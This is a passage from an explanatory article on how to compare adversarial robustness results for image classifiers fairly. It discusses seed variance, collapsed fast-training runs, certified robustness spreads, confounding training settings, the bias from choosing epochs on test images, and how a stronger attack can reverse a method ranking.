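The "±" in a robustness table may measure variation from something other than training seeds. Croce and colleagues report the spread over four attack seeds on fixed models. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated robustness-testing tool, uses "5 independent random seeds" to vary the data sample and the attack's starting points. The NeurIPS conference's checklist asks authors to state which factors their error bars cover. Many papers have no error bars. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), for example, has "No" for error bars in its completed checklist.

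Two papers report the spread over training runs on CIFAR-10 for several methods. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) tests a training method that encourages similar predictions on adversarial examples made from two altered copies of an image. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares forms of adversarial training that need less computation with the usual multi-step kind. The table also includes Pan's result from the first section.

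| Training | Source | Seeds | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* | 5 | 45.85 ± 0.25% | 40.71 ± 0.28% |
| With consistency term | *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* | 5 | 56.50 ± 0.27% | 48.87 ± 0.14% |
| With 10-step PGD | *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* | 3 | | 46.95 ± 0.54% |
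| With 2-step PGD | *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* | 3 | | 42.97 ± 0.65% |
| Fast training with a safeguard | *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* | 4 | | 50.45 ± 0.20% |

The standard deviations range from 0.14 to 0.65 points, so the spreads in the invented example are realistic. The differences between them mean little, because a standard deviation from three runs is a very rough estimate. If the true value were 0.3, the estimate from three seeds would fall between 0.05 and 0.58 in 95% of cases.

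Five seeds are needed to establish differences of a point or less under PGD-20, such as the one between methods A and B, but not to establish the consistency term's lead of more than 10 points.

#### When some runs collapse

A mean and standard deviation can be misleading if some of a method's training runs fail completely. This happens in fast adversarial training, which saves computation by training against a single-step attack. Partway through training, a model can undergo catastrophic overfitting, in which its robustness to PGD falls almost to zero while it remains robust to the single-step attack.

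Pan's fast method, without its safeguard, collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. If five runs scored 50% and five scored 0%, the mean would be 25% and the standard deviation about 26 points, though no model would have scored near 25%. Reporting the number of collapsed runs and the scores of the others is more useful. Leaving out the collapsed runs would hide the method's main weakness.

The collapse can be very quick. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tracked the agreement between the input gradients before and after the training attack's step. In one run, the agreement began to fall at batch 3,775, and accuracy under PGD visibly separated from accuracy under the single-step attack only about 50 batches later. Pan's safeguard checks PGD-10 accuracy on validation images after each epoch and replaces the weights with their running average if that accuracy drops too far. None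 of the runs with the safeguard collapsed.

### Why certified robustness varied far more

Le and Cao's standard deviation of 28.9 points across ten MNIST seeds is about 100 times the typical spreads above. They stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, then tried to certify it on 100 test images at several budgets. They repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars.

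| Dataset | Budget | Mean certified share | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 |

The small number of test images explains little of the MNIST spread, since sampling 100 images gives a standard error of at most 5 points. Networks from some seeds also scored consistently higher than others on MNIST. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, the networks' scores on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.966 on MNIST, but as low as 0.311 on the Mars images.

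The budgets matter more because Le and Cao chose a range where the certified share falls from high to low. On MNIST it falls by about 30 points for each extra 0.001 of budget, so a seed that shifts this curve sideways by 0.001 changes the score by about 30 points. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 87.3% on clean images to 45.8% at 8/255, an average of only 1.3 points per 0.001. A shift of one-seventh of the budget, the same proportion as on MNIST, would change its accuracy by only about 6 points.

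Some of the spread may also come from differences in how hard the networks are to verify, which don't affect PGD-20 accuracy. Le and Cao also trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which doesn't control how a network behaves under attack. Adversarial training does, so its results probably vary less from seed to seed.

Le and Cao also compare their spreads with the largest improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from 2.04 to 9.85 points. It is fair to criticize these papers for not reporting confidence intervals, but their methods are designed to improve certification, and their results may vary much less between seeds than those of small, ordinarily trained networks.

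### Training settings as confounders

More seeds reduce random error but can't correct an unfair comparison. If two methods differ in their training settings as well as in the idea being tested, the score difference combines both effects.

Pang and colleagues looked at the settings used by 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10. The methods used batch sizes from 32 to 256, training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs, and three values of weight decay, a setting that pulls the network's weights towards zero during training. Pang and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time.

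Weight decay had the largest effect. With ordinary PGD training on a wide network, reducing it from $5\times10^{-4}$ to $1\times10^{-4}$ lowered PGD-10 accuracy by 7.15 points, from 56.60% to 49.45%. Clean accuracy fell only from 86.07% to 85.87%, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the loss of robustness. Their results for PGD training and TRADES on the same architecture show how weight decay can determine which method ranks higher.

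| Method | Weight decay | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| TRADES | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 54.60% | 50.94% |
| PGD training | $5\times10^{-4}$ | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | $5\times10^{-4}$ | 57.41% | 53.83% |

TRADES beats PGD training at both weight decay values when the two methods use the same one. But PGD training at $5\times10^{-4}$ beats TRADES at $2\times10^{-4}$ by 2.0 points under PGD-10 and 1.25 under AutoAttack. This mismatch is realistic because the best-known implementations of the two methods used these values. Training five seeds of each method with these settings would have produced a narrow interval around a difference caused mostly by weight decay.

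Other settings changed PGD-10 accuracy by several percentage points. On the wide network, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 cut it to 50.17%, but raising the learning rate fourfold as well brought it back to 55.49%. On a smaller network, replacing stochastic gradient descent with the Adam optimiser cut it from 53.58% to 48.87%.

Using identical settings for both methods removes the mismatch, but the shared values may suit one method better. The alternative is to tune each method on validation images, giving each the same number of trials. If the methods rank in the same order at several reasonable settings, as TRADES and PGD training do at equal weight decay, the result depends less on whether the settings are shared or tuned separately.

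### Choosing which epoch to test

Training produces new weights after every epoch, so an evaluator must choose which to attack. In ordinary training the last epoch is usually close to the best, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this is not true of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, PGD-10 accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although performance on the attacked training images kept improving. They call this robust overfitting, and they also found it on other datasets and with TRADES.

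The choice of epoch can therefore make one method appear better than another. The published TRADES network came from an early epoch and scored 56.6% under a 20-step attack. Rice and colleagues also stopped ordinary PGD training early and scored 57.7% with the same architecture and attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its score fell to 49.4%.

*Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* similarly reports a lead that depends on which checkpoint is compared. Under PGD-100, its method beats standard adversarial training by 11.5 points at the last epoch (56.38% against 44.86%), but by only 4.7 points at each method's best epoch (57.39% against 52.67%). Most of the larger gap comes from preventing overfitting, which is a real benefit, but early stopping provides much of it without extra training.

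#### The bias from choosing on the test images

Picking the epoch with the highest PGD score on the test images biases that score upward, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually high partly by luck. If ten epochs are equally good and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest score will be about 0.3 points too high on average, half of method B's lead over method A.

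The bias doesn't reliably cancel out when comparing methods, because a method whose accuracy varies more from epoch to epoch gains more from picking the best epoch. Rice and colleagues trained one network with extra unlabelled images, and its accuracy varied widely even late in training. The accuracy averaged 52.9% over the last five epochs but reached 59.8% at the best epoch.

Choosing the epoch on validation images removes this bias. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images (2%) and chose the epoch with the best PGD accuracy on them. The network from that epoch scored 53.1% on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the epoch with the best test score, so the bias was small in this case.

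Papers still differ in how they choose which epoch to report. Pan chose epochs on validation images, while *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* assumes that no validation set exists. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports both the epoch with the best PGD-10 accuracy and the last one. Reporting both reveals overfitting, but the best-epoch accuracy is unbiased only if the epoch was chosen on images not used to measure that accuracy.

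### The same attack need not be equally strong

Suppose the comparison of methods A and B uses fair settings and epochs selected using validation images. A stronger attack on all ten models then lowers every A score by 1.0 point and every B score by 1.9 points.

| | PGD-20 | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, mean | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| Method B, mean | 51.7% | 49.8% |
| B minus A | 0.6 | −0.3 |
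| 95% interval | 0.14 to 1.06 | −0.76 to 0.16 |

The order reverses. The new interval includes zero, so it doesn't establish that A is better, but the evidence for B has gone.

The first interval was a correct calculation for PGD-20 accuracy. Robust accuracy is a different quantity. For a model $f$, let $m(f)$ be the share of test images that PGD-20 leaves correctly classified even though an allowed adversarial example exists. PGD-20 accuracy is then $R(f)+m(f)$, and the difference between the methods' means is

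$$\bar A_B-\bar A_A=(\bar R_B-\bar R_A)+(\bar m_B-\bar m_A).$$

Training more seeds gives a more precise estimate of the left side but doesn't remove the last term. With 100 seeds per method and the same spreads, the PGD-20 interval would narrow to about 0.51 to 0.69 points in favour of B, but A would still be ahead under the stronger attack.

Real methods show this effect too. The consistency term's lead over standard adversarial training falls from 10.65 points under PGD-20 to 8.16 under AutoAttack, because AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 7.63 points with the term and 5.14 points without it. The same paper also added to TRADES a form of the term based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of predicted probabilities differ. This raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 50.83% to 53.58% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 46.32% to 43.25%. The network gave its top class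 an average probability of only 0.37 on clean images, and the paper suggests that this unusually low confidence made it vulnerable to AutoAttack.

Pang and colleagues found a smaller case with a schedule that begins training against weaker attacks. The schedule lowered PGD-10 accuracy only from 53.58% to 53.22% and raised clean accuracy by 4 points, which looked like a good tradeoff. But accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% to 46.04%.

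Comparing the two methods therefore requires running the stronger attack on every seed of both and computing a new interval from those scores. If that takes too much computation, running it on two or three seeds per method can show whether it lowers both methods' scores by similar amounts. In the example, drops of 1.0 and 1.9 points would show that the 0.6-point lead under PGD-20 is not enough to tell which method is more robust.
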